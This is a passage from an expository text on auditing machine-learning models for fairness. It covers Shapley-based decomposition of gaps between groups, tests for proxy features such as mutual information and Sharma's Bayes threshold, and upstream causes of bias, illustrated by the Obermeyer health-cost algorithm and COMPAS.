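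Comparing only applicants who would repay can change which feature contributes most to the gap. Suppose that in the invented loan data these applicants average 5.5 for income, 11 for credit history and 0.1 for career gaps in group A, and 5.3, 10.5 and 0.4 in group B. The score gap among them is 1.8 points, of which income accounts for 0.4, credit history for 0.5 and career gaps for 0.9. Career gaps therefore account for half of the gap among these applicants, compared with 29% among all applicants.

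Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, divide an error-rate gap in two nested stages, a method that economists developed for income inequality. In the first stage the players are the groups. If v is the model's true positive rate divided by the rate of a random guesser, the men's share is:

½ × [v(everyone) + v(men) − v(women)]

The women's share has the last two terms swapped, so subtracting it from the men's share gives v(men) − v(women), which is the ordinary gap expressed in a different unit. In the second stage, the features are the players, and the Shapley formula divides each group's share among them.

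Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied this to the Adult records with a four-feature model. The shares were 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women. A random guesser would find half the high earners, so the difference of 0.482 means the model recognised high-earning men about 24 percentage points more often than high-earning women.

| Feature | Men's share | Women's share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 |
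| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.047 | 0.565 | 0.482 |

With only two groups, the first stage adds nothing to a simple count. The separate columns are more useful because they show who would gain or lose from a change. Age helps the model recognise high-earning men but does almost nothing to help it recognise high-earning women, so reducing the role of age would narrow the gap mainly by making the model worse for men. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also provide a significance test for each difference. The difference for education is not significant, so the data give no good reason to blame education for the gap.

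Marital status narrows the gap here, but Begley and colleagues found that it widened the gap on the same records. These results are compatible because Begley and colleagues compared all men with all women, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared only men and women who actually earned more than $50,000, and their models used different features. A claim that marital status "causes the bias" is therefore incomplete without the measure of the gap and the model used.

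*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) uses a simpler method that shuffles one feature at a time among the people in the data and recalculates the fairness score. The change in the score measures how much that feature contributes to the unfairness. The method works for any fairness measure an auditor can compute, but the changes need not add up to the gap.

### Choices that alter the shares

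The features' shares can add up exactly to the gap between groups without being individually correct. In the town with two postcodes, the average scores of the two racial groups differ by 8 points. Independent filling assigns all 8 points to postcode, while conditional filling assigns 4 to postcode and 4 to race.

Each feature's share also depends on the rule used to divide the total. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Equal Surplus value, which gives each feature the amount it contributes alone and splits the remainder equally. The total stayed at 0.482, but age's contribution rose from 0.430 to 0.817 and education's fell from 0.067 to −0.152. They suggest running five such rules and accepting a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three agree. This makes the conclusion less dependent on any one rule, but all five use the same data and model, so they can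 all be wrong in the same way.

Since 1973, economists have used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition for a related problem, studying pay gaps between men and women. It fits a separate pay formula for each group and splits the gap into two parts. The "explained" part comes from differences in characteristics such as education, and the "unexplained" part comes from differences in how those characteristics translate into pay. To calculate the explained part, the analyst has to choose one group's formula as the reference.

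Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition at admission raised men's death rate by 2.1 points. With men as the reference, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, though not by a statistically significant amount. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained model, though most of these reversals were not statistically significant. Quintero and colleagues advise reporting both directions, because averaging them, as a Shapley approach would, hides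 the conflict.

The invented lender avoids this problem by applying one formula to everybody, but its decomposition can't show whether the formula's weights are right for each group. If a career gap predicted default in group A but not in group B, the weight of −3 would be wrong for group B, yet the 1.2 points would be the same. To check the weight, the auditor would have to compare scores with actual repayments in each group.

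### Experiments with planted biases

The cause of a gap is seldom known in real data, so it is hard to check whether a decomposition has found it. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the SHAP documentation, avoids this problem by simulating 10,000 loan applicants and deliberately adding errors to their records. The simulated men and women have the same true risk of default. The model predicts that risk from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, and the article divides the gap between men's and women's average predicted risk among these features.

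| Scenario | Planted error | Gap in predicted risk | Where the decomposition puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | Nowhere |
| B | Records understate women's income | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| C | Records omit some of women's late payments | Women look safer | Late payments |
| D | Records omit some of women's defaults | None | Nowhere |
| E | As in D, but the model also has a shopping score that correlates with sex | Women look safer | Shopping score |
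| F | As in E, and records also understate women's job history | None measurable | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |
| G | As in F, but the model also has sex as a feature | A gap appears | Sex and job history |

In B and C, the error is in one feature, and the decomposition correctly assigns the gap to that feature. But the chart for B would look the same if women in the simulation really did earn less. The lender would then need a different remedy, because it can correct a reporting error but not a true income.

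Dividing the gap among the features misses the error in Scenario D. The model learns from incorrect outcomes, but no feature lets it tell women from men, so the error does not produce a gap in its scores. Comparing the recorded default rates would have immediately given reason to suspect a problem, because the simulation marks 40% of men and only 30% of women as defaulters.

In E, the decomposition identifies the feature through which the error enters the scores, but not the source of the error. The shopping score is measured correctly. The model uses it as a proxy for sex because the faulty default records make women look safer than they are. If an auditor altered the shopping score, the faulty records would remain, and the error could enter through another feature that correlates with sex.

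Scenario G separates the two problems by giving the model sex as a feature. The shopping score no longer has to stand in for it, so the whole effect of the missing defaults moves to sex, while the part due to job history stays where it was. The SHAP documentation recommends this for diagnosis only, since the resulting model discriminates more openly. The test is also less conclusive outside a simulation, because men and women may differ in their risk of default for reasons that no other feature records. The effect assigned to sex would then include that difference along with any mistakes in the labels.

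The simulation is also an easy case because it has only a handful of features and never more than two planted errors. Each decision tree in the model makes only one split, so no two features have a joint effect to divide. The results show that the method can work when the errors are few and the model is simple, but they don't show how often it would find the cause in a lender's real system.

### Contributions that cancel

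In scenario F, an auditor who checked only the total would have stopped investigating. The same could happen with the invented loan model. If group B's average income were 6.6 instead of 4.5, income would contribute −3.2 points to the gap, offsetting the 2.0 from credit history and the 1.2 from career gaps, and both groups would average 19.7.

Equal averages do not help everyone in group B. A member with an income of 5 and the group's usual credit history and career gap scores 16.5, well below the average, because the higher incomes that make the averages equal belong to other people. The SHAP documentation makes the same point about women in scenario F who lack the shopping habits that offset their understated job histories.

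Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure this with a cancellation ratio:

C = 1 − |total gap| / (sum of the features' gaps, ignoring signs)

In the original loan data, every contribution has the same sign, so C is 1 − 4.2/4.2, or 0. In the altered version, it is 1 − 0/6.4, or 1. A low ratio is reassuring only if the gaps are also small, because a model that disadvantages one group through every feature also has a ratio of 0.

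They calculated the ratio for medical image models that detect skin cancer or glaucoma, comparing people with the same true diagnosis. When training penalised only the gap in outputs, the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83. When it also penalised the gaps in individual contributions, the ratio fell to between 0.29 and 0.46. So a model trained only to equalise its outputs may do it largely by offsetting one difference with another. Begley and colleagues saw this in their own corrected model, where sex and relationship almost exactly offset marital status and the other features. But the "features" in the image study are numbers inside a neural network, which nobody can inspect as they would income. With many such numbers, some cancellation would happen by chance.

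Whether cancellation is unfair depends on what equality requires. Mougan and colleagues argue that equal treatment means more than equal outcomes. They define it as every group having the same distribution of attributions. To test for it, they train a second model to predict people's group from their attributions. If it does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. They prove that equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity, but parity can hold without it.

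This standard is probably too strict to define discrimination. For example, a college that corrected test scores for coaching would violate it. A high cancellation ratio is better treated as a reason to check whether the difference in each feature is justified.

Two groups can also be approved at different rates when every feature contributes zero to the gap in their average scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) has an example with two yes-or-no features, each present in half of people, and a score equal to the first feature minus the second. People in one group have both features or neither, so they all score 0. People in the other group have exactly one, and half of them score 1 and half −1. The two groups have the same average score, and each feature has the same average attribution in both. If the lender approves everyone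 who scores above 0.5, it approves half of the group with exactly one feature and nobody in the other group.

Dividing the approval decision instead of the score solves this case, since each feature then gets 25 of the 50 percentage points. A more general solution is to compare the groups' whole score distributions. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) measures the gap by how far one group's scores must move to match the other group's distribution, and divides that distance among the features with Shapley values. A follow-up, *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (2021), separates the movement that favours a group from the movement that harms it. Comparing distributions takes more computing time, which the 2020 paper suggests reducing by treating related features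 as one player in the Shapley calculation.

### Local explanations as bias detectors

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, tested a looser version of the procedure. Their pipeline explains individual predictions, averages the explanations within each group and compares the averages. They ran it with LIME, SHAP and DiCE. DiCE looks for a small change to a person's record that would reverse the decision. On the main datasets, the Adult records and 2023 census data from California and Louisiana, a random forest predicted high income.

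The pipeline and the exact decomposition explain decisions about different sets of people. To study demographic parity, Papanikou and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP only to people with a favourable prediction. Everyone in that sample has the same decision, and the gap in favourable decisions depends on the people left out, so the differences between groups in feature attributions cannot add up to that gap.

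| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favourable predictions, men minus women | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| Difference in the average attribution to sex, LIME | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Difference in the average attribution to sex, SHAP | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that attributions show signs of unfairness where the fairness measures do. LIME ranks the three datasets in the same order as the gaps, but SHAP puts Adult last, with a difference close to zero, although its gap is larger than California's. SHAP's results for race are harder to reconcile with the conclusion, because its differences have opposite signs in Adult and Louisiana even though White people received more favourable predictions than Black people in both.

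All of these datasets had a clear gap, as did the COMPAS records that Papanikou and colleagues added as a check. The study therefore can't show how often the pipeline would raise a false alarm about a model with no gap. The samples were also small, with 100 people for each combination of group and outcome type, or 50 in Louisiana.

The study's evidence on how to average attributions is more persuasive. When Papanikou and colleagues ignored the signs of LIME's attributions on Adult, sex looked about equally important for men and women. When they kept the signs, sex pushed men towards a favourable prediction and women away from one. Retraining the models without sex shrank the gap between men and women only from 0.165 to 0.152 on Adult but halved it in Louisiana, from 0.256 to 0.129, so the effect of deleting a protected attribute varies greatly between datasets.

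DiCE measures the gap among people who received an unfavourable prediction. On the Adult dataset, their average distance to a record that would have succeeded was 3.91 for men and 5.11 for women. These distances show how far each group is from approval, which no division of the average gap can show, but they don't split the gap among the features.

These group averages don't show which individuals were treated unfairly. In *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023) looked for such people by switching each person's recorded sex, and "husband" or "wife" where it appeared, then checking whether the prediction changed. LIME, SHAP and a third explanation tool helped them find bias across a dataset but often failed to identify the individual predictions that had changed.

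## Finding features that stand in for a protected attribute

A model can give race almost no direct weight and still favour one racial group heavily. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) describes a tool that trains a small neural network on a dataset and checks the network for bias. On the Adult census records, race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, against 0.891 for years of education and 0.688 for marital status. Yet one racial group received favourable predictions at 0.564 times the rate of the other, far below the 0.8 threshold set by the 80% rule of thumb.

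The direct effect of race looks too small to produce that ratio. These SHAP values are in log-odds, so a value of 0.010 changes a person's odds of a favourable prediction by about 1%. This low average probably doesn't hide a large penalty on a minority. About 85% of the people in the records are White, and if the figure is the usual mean of absolute values, uniformly lowering everyone else's odds by about 4% would produce it.

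Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affects the predictions through correlated features. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and some of the gap may reflect real differences in income. The network is also the tool's own, and nobody uses it to make decisions. They calculated the ratio from 500 people, after using a numerical cut-off to split five racial categories into two groups. They admit that this cut-off does not suit attributes with more than two categories.

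Mougan and colleagues show more generally why the attribution given to the protected attribute is a poor test for discrimination. They prove that an attribution of zero guarantees demographic parity for a linear model whose features are all independent of each other. But the other features then carry no information about the protected attribute, so the guarantee covers only data without proxies.

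In other data, the attribution can be zero with either way of filling in absent features. In an example adapted from theirs, a model's score is −2, −1, 1 or 2, each equally common. Everyone who scores −2 or 2 belongs to one group, and everyone who scores −1 or 1 belongs to the other. Both groups average 0, so learning a person's group doesn't change the expected score, and group membership gets an attribution of zero. A lender that approved everyone above 1.5 would still approve half of the first group and nobody in the second.

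Developers can also hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute from its feature attributions while barely changing its decisions. When Begley and colleagues suppressed the contribution of sex on the Adult records, more than 98% of the predictions stayed the same. The attribution of zero for sex was accurate, because switching a person's recorded sex no longer changed the output, but it did not show that the output was unrelated to sex. Their division of the gap among the features still revealed the problem, because the total barely fell and the share attributed to sex shifted to marital status and relationship.

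That shift in credit pointed to the likely proxies. But an outside auditor usually cannot retrain the model to look for such shifts, so they need tests that work on the data and the finished model.

### Capacity and use

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the definitions researchers and lawyers have used and finds that they disagree. Some definitions count any feature that correlates with race as a proxy, while others require that the model use the feature, or use it because of the correlation. Tschantz separates two elements that most definitions combine. Capacity is how accurately someone could work out the protected attribute from the feature, and use is whether the feature affects the model's output.

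A feature can reveal a protected attribute without affecting the model's decisions. A lender may hold applicants' first names, which reveal sex quite accurately, but if the model ignores names, they cannot affect anyone's score. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, argue that a claimant under European law has to show both that the feature can reveal the attribute and that the model uses the feature. For a single feature, use is easy to test by changing the feature and running the model again. It is harder to test whether the feature reveals too much about the attribute, because someone has to decide how to measure this and where to set the limit.

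American lenders have no agreed method for deciding which features stand in for a protected attribute. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study by Emily Black and colleagues, draws on interviews with 35 lawyers, engineers, outside specialists and regulators who work on lending discrimination. Most firms start by reading through a model's features for protected attributes and for anything with no intuitive link to creditworthiness, then look for features that correlate strongly with a protected attribute. Many keep a red list of banned features, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a green list of those with a defensible link to credit. One lawyer complained that regulators had given "no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance", so each firm decides for itself which features to ban and which to analyze further.

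### Measuring association

Correlation is the simplest measure of how well a feature can stand in for a protected attribute. It works for numbers, such as age and length of credit history, but not directly for categories such as occupation. Mutual information, which works for both, measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about a person's protected group. It is zero when the feature and the group are independent.

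Weerts and colleagues calculated the mutual information between sex and other features in the Adult records. Relationship, a person's relation to the head of the household, was the strongest candidate proxy for sex, scoring 0.271. Marital status scored 0.112 and education 0.005. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their published counts imply that a perfect proxy for sex would score only about 0.64 on these records. Relationship therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, more than the 27% a reader would infer from a scale of 0 to 1.

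Even the 43% figure is misleading, because it averages people whose sex the feature predicts almost perfectly with people whose sex it barely helps predict. All but one of the 19,716 husbands are men and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women, and together these groups make up 45% of the people in the data. Of the 12,583 people listed as "not in family", 53% are men. An auditor who looks only at the average could miss a value that almost determines a person's sex, so Weerts and colleagues recommend also inspecting the table of counts.

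### Predicting the group

Another approach is to train a second model to predict each person's group from the features, as Feldman and colleagues proposed for disparate impact. If the features reveal the group, the second model will do better than chance. Auditors often measure its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. This approach can find curved relationships and combinations of features that correlation misses. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same kind of model that the lender uses for its decisions, so that the test can find any pattern the lender's model could use.

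But predicting the group from the features measures capacity alone, so it raises false alarms about features that the lender's model ignores. Mougan and colleagues avoid this by predicting the group from the attributions, which is their test for equal treatment. They split the data into three parts:

1. They train the model under examination on the first part.
2. They calculate SHAP values for people in the second part and train an "inspector" to predict each person's group from those values, leaving out any attribution to the protected attribute itself.
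3. They measure the inspector's AUC on the third part.

With independent filling, a feature that the model ignores gets an attribution of zero for everyone, so it cannot help the inspector. The test therefore covers both whether a feature can stand in for the protected attribute and whether the model uses it.

Mougan and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated people with three features, one of which correlated with group membership. When that feature did not affect the outcome, predicting the group from the features still flagged a problem, while the inspector's AUC stayed at about 0.5. When the feature did affect the outcome, the inspector detected it.

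An auditor can also use the inspector to find likely proxies by checking which attributions it relies on. On US census income data, with race as the protected attribute, the inspector relied heavily on education and much less on weekly working hours. Mougan and colleagues call education a "highly discriminatory proxy", but the test shows only that the model uses education and that the effect of education differs between racial groups. The same would probably be true of any accurate model of income, and whether that is fair depends on what the prediction is for.

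In *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023) also combine attributions with associations. They link every pair of features in a network, weight each link by the strength of the pair's association, and spread SHAP values along the links so that credit given to a proxy reaches the protected attribute. This could help to rank suspected proxies. But the links describe the data rather than the model, so the protected attribute can also receive credit from a feature that the model uses for an unrelated reason.

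### A threshold that allows for the size of the group

None of these measures tells a lender where to draw the line. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test with an explicit threshold. It looks for the single most revealing value of a feature, such as "husband", instead of averaging over all values. For one feature and one protected group, it works as follows:

1. Divide the feature's values into regions. Each category is a region of its own, and a numerical feature can be split into, say, ten ranges with equal numbers of people.
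2. Calculate the share of group members in each region. Sharma uses a cautious lower estimate, so that a handful of people cannot trigger an alarm by chance.
3. Compare the highest share with the threshold T. If it reaches T, the feature counts as a proxy.

The threshold is:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence the user demands. If B is 19, a value counts as revealing when group members are at least 19 times as likely as other people to have it. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a random person belongs to the group are π/(1 − π). Among people with a value that is B times as common in the group as outside it, the odds are B times as high. Converting those odds to a share gives T.

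When the group is half the population, T is 9.5/(0.5 + 9.5), or 0.95. When it is 3% of the population, T is 0.57/(0.97 + 0.57), or 0.37. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would make proxies for small groups much harder to find, as the last column shows.

| Group's share of the population | T when B is 19 | B needed to reach a fixed threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.37 | 614 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 76 |
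| 50% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 4.75 |

Sharma compared the test with five measures of average association on simulated data in which the group made up 20% of 10,000 people. In one simulation, group members were concentrated in a narrow middle range of a numerical feature. The feature would look harmless with a correlation of 0.02 and an AUC of 0.52, but the true share of group members in that range was 83%. In another, only 1% of people had the value that revealed group membership, and mutual information was 0.009. The new test gave estimates of 0.78 and 0.74, much closer to the truth. Both are below the threshold of 0.83, so the test would often miss a proxy that only just qualifies, though it reliably found stronger ones.

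On the Adult records, with B set at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" for being female. It also flagged work as a private household servant, a job held by only 242 people, 94% of them women. For race, it flagged Jamaica and Haiti as countries of origin that are proxies for being Black, and nine countries as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information would have ranked "United States" above all nine, even though being born there barely helps identify who is Asian.

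With B set at 19, no value of marital status was flagged as a proxy for sex. People recorded as married and living with a civilian spouse, for example, are 89% male, which corresponds to a B of only 3.8. Yet marital status is one of the two features that took over when Begley and colleagues suppressed sex. A lender that set B at 3, as Sharma does in a different example, would have flagged the married value.

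With a small group, the test can have the opposite problem and flag a weak proxy. It flagged being from the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other race", although only 20% of people from there were in that category. They were far more likely than most people to be in it, but a lender that assumed they all were would be wrong four times out of five.

Lenders seldom know their applicants' race, so they usually estimate it from surname and address. Errors in these estimates distort the measured share of group members. If the estimate gives every group member a 90% probability and everyone else 10%, a region that is actually 95% group members will appear to be 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this correction fails when the feature being tested is also an input to the estimate. For example, a lender that estimates race from addresses cannot use those estimates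 to test postcode, the best-known proxy for race.

Sharma pairs the test with a way of adjusting flagged features instead of dropping them. He works for Upstart, an American online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The formula is simple enough for anyone to check, but Sharma lets the lender choose B and suggests using features the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points. A lender could follow that advice and set B just high enough for all its existing features to pass. An outside auditor should ask how the lender chose B and repeat the test with lower values.

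### Proxies made of several features

Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a person's group only when combined. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants are women, and that women are five times as likely as men to have a certain value of one feature, and likewise for a second feature. Of the applicants with each value, 83% are women, which is below the threshold of 0.95. If the two features are otherwise unrelated, women are 25 times as likely as men to have both values, and 96% of the applicants with both are women.

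Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither the school's name nor the graduation year reveals an applicant's sex on its own, but together they identify older graduates as men. An auditor who knew the school's history could create a feature that combines the two, but nobody can anticipate every such combination. A decision tree trained to predict sex from the two original features would find the combination without anyone having to specify it.

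In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a council offered free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Pension status was a weak predictor of sex across the whole population, but combined with age it predicted sex exactly for people aged 60 to 64, because only the women in that group had reached pension age. The courts therefore treated the policy as direct discrimination against men of that age.

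Searching for such combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and an auditor may also need to search within subgroups and for several protected attributes. Some combinations will look revealing by chance, so any found in one sample should be checked in another. Tschantz warns that so many features have some capacity that an auditor could "go proxy fishing" and accuse almost any of them. He suggests starting with the features that have the most capacity or that also show other elements, such as use.

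Testing whether a model uses a stand-in for a protected attribute is harder when the stand-in is a combination of features. A tester can easily change "wife" to "husband", but not how female an applicant's whole record looks. Weerts and colleagues discuss photographs, in which thousands of pixels together reveal skin colour. A map of the pixels that affect the output may highlight the face without showing whether the model responds to skin colour or to something else there. A proper test would need pairs of photographs that differ only in skin colour. For loan records, the attribution inspector is a partial substitute for such a test, because it can combine the effects of all the features the model uses.

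Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes comparing whole decision tools instead of searching for individual proxy features. He says American law has no clear test for proxies and suggests favouring the tool with the weakest total proxy power. This approach suits a lender choosing between similar models, but it gives less guidance when the tools produce different results, which Fagan acknowledges is the harder case. He suggests lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time.

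### Legitimate features that reveal the group

Some features reveal group membership but are still reasonable to use. Length of credit history reveals a good deal about age, since a 22-year-old cannot have 30 years of it, but it also helps predict how reliably a person repays. American lenders use credit scores even though average scores differ between racial groups. A high result on any of the tests above doesn't show whether a feature is like these or like a postcode that a lender uses only because it reveals race.

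One way to distinguish them is by the source of the feature's predictive power. Sharma cites a definition from Federal Reserve researchers, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with the group. An auditor can check this by testing whether the feature still predicts repayment among people of the same group. In the town with two postcodes, everyone in a postcode belongs to the same race, so postcode cannot predict anything within a race, and any predictive power it has must come from its association with race. By this definition, credit history is not a proxy for age if applicants with longer histories default less often than others of the same age.

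Sharma objects that this definition requires repayment records and makes the answer depend on the outcome that the lender is predicting. The definition is also very lenient, because a feature would not count as a proxy if 95% of its predictive power came from race and 5% from something else. It works better for an auditor as a follow-up check on features that the other tests have flagged, and the size of the remaining effect matters more than whether there is one.

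According to Weerts and colleagues, European courts instead find direct discrimination when a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. A decision-maker generally cannot justify using such a criterion, however well it predicts. In a country that bars same-sex couples from marrying, a credit model that rewarded marriage would discriminate directly by sexual orientation. "Husband" and "wife" would almost certainly qualify as proxies for sex, because their meanings depend on it. Country of birth probably would not qualify as a proxy for race, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that it does not establish a person's ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept the link even though all 23 people from Laos in the Adult records are Asian or Pacific Islander.

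Firms can stop investigating a feature too early because they consider it legitimate. A bank lawyer interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* saw little value in statistical tests when the inputs were ordinary credit data, partly because the bank would not know what to change. An engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too. Such a firm would not test for age, even though credit history readily reveals it.

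Checking whether a feature predicts the outcome within each group also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a defendant's neighbourhood will predict arrests among people of every race, even if residents everywhere offend at the same rate. Neighbourhood would then pass the check as a legitimate predictor, because the error is in the arrest records that the check relies on.

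## Causes of bias that lie outside the model

The tests described so far measure only how a model's features affect its score. In the invented loan data, they show that group B's shorter credit histories lower its members' scores by two points on average, but not why the histories are shorter. Banks may have turned the group away for decades, its members may be younger, or credit bureaus may have missed some of their accounts. These causes are not visible in the model, and each needs a different remedy.

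Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis. Most attributions describe associations relative to some reference data. Reading them as causes requires assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often. An auditor who changes an applicant's recorded income can see how the score changes, but not how the applicant's savings, debts or chance of repaying would change if she really earned more.

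### Where bias enters before training

The table lists five recurring upstream causes of bias, gives an example of each, and shows how far attributions could help an auditor who did not already suspect the cause.

| Cause | Example | What attributions could show |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | A hospital wants to find the sickest patients, but its model predicts their costs | Which features predict cost, but not that cost is the wrong target |
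| Mistaken labels | Records omit some of women's defaults | The proxy through which the error enters, if there is one |
| Unequal measurement | Records understate women's income | That income carries the gap, but not whether the records or the incomes differ |
| Missing people | A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused | Nothing about the missing people's repayment |
| Past discrimination | A model learns from the decisions of biased loan clerks | The features that have replaced race, but not why they matter |

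The simulations with planted errors support the rows on labels and measurement.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) works through an example of past discrimination. Some clerks set interest rates by salary and race, and charge non-White borrowers more. A lender trains a model on their decisions and leaves race out, as the law requires. Suppose neighbourhood wealth and race are on the same scale, have a correlation of r, and are both unrelated to salary. The model then gives neighbourhood wealth r times the weight that the clerks gave race. At a correlation of 0.6, it reproduces 60% of the racial penalty as a penalty on poor neighbourhoods.

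An attribution would correctly show that the model uses neighbourhood, although no clerk ever looked at a borrower's neighbourhood. The lender could defend the feature as a measure of wealth. To refute this, an auditor would need the clerks' original decisions and each borrower's race.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) audited a commercial tool that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone above the 55th.

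The developer had excluded race from the inputs, which came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The algorithm used these to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually complete data on the system: its inputs, scores and target, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared Black and White patients with the same score, first on how ill they turned out to be and then on how much their care cost.

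At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the study also used laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

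Costs, however, were nearly equal. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore well calibrated for cost, which the algorithm predicted, but poorly calibrated for illness, which the hospital cared about.

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a White one. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of costs had to understate Black patients' needs.

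The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating an algorithm without this fault. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models had the same type of inputs, again without race, but different targets. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

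| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%. It also reduced the selected patients' share of costs, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. The simulation produced a much higher Black share, 46.5%, but it used patients' actual later health, which a model has to predict. The simulated figure is therefore better read as a measure of the fault than as a forecast of what a new model would achieve.

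The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the model's target to an index of predicted health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training process, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

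Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as a small correction, but their test gives a p-value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

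An auditor who had SHAP but no medical records would probably have missed all this. With independent filling, race would get an attribution of zero, because the algorithm did not use it. Past costs and diagnoses would presumably rank high, and both are sensible predictors of future costs. Dividing the gap between groups among the features would have misled the auditor, because the gap favored Black patients. Their scores were slightly higher on average (the 52nd percentile, against the 50th), and they made up 17.7% of those selected automatically but only 12% of the sample. Their share of those selected should have been even larger, because they were sicker.

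A high attribution for past costs might still have usefully led auditors to ask why a measure of medical need relied on spending. Answering that question required data on an outcome that the algorithm did not predict. Auditors in other fields could make the same comparison wherever the recorded target differs from the real aim. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring tools that predict supervisors' ratings and policing tools that predict recorded crime.

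### Explaining COMPAS from outside

Researchers who studied COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, had much less information because its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. They had to infer the formula's contents from the scores, and they disagreed about the role of race.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains the method behind the journalists' charge of racial bias. ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court and jail records. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

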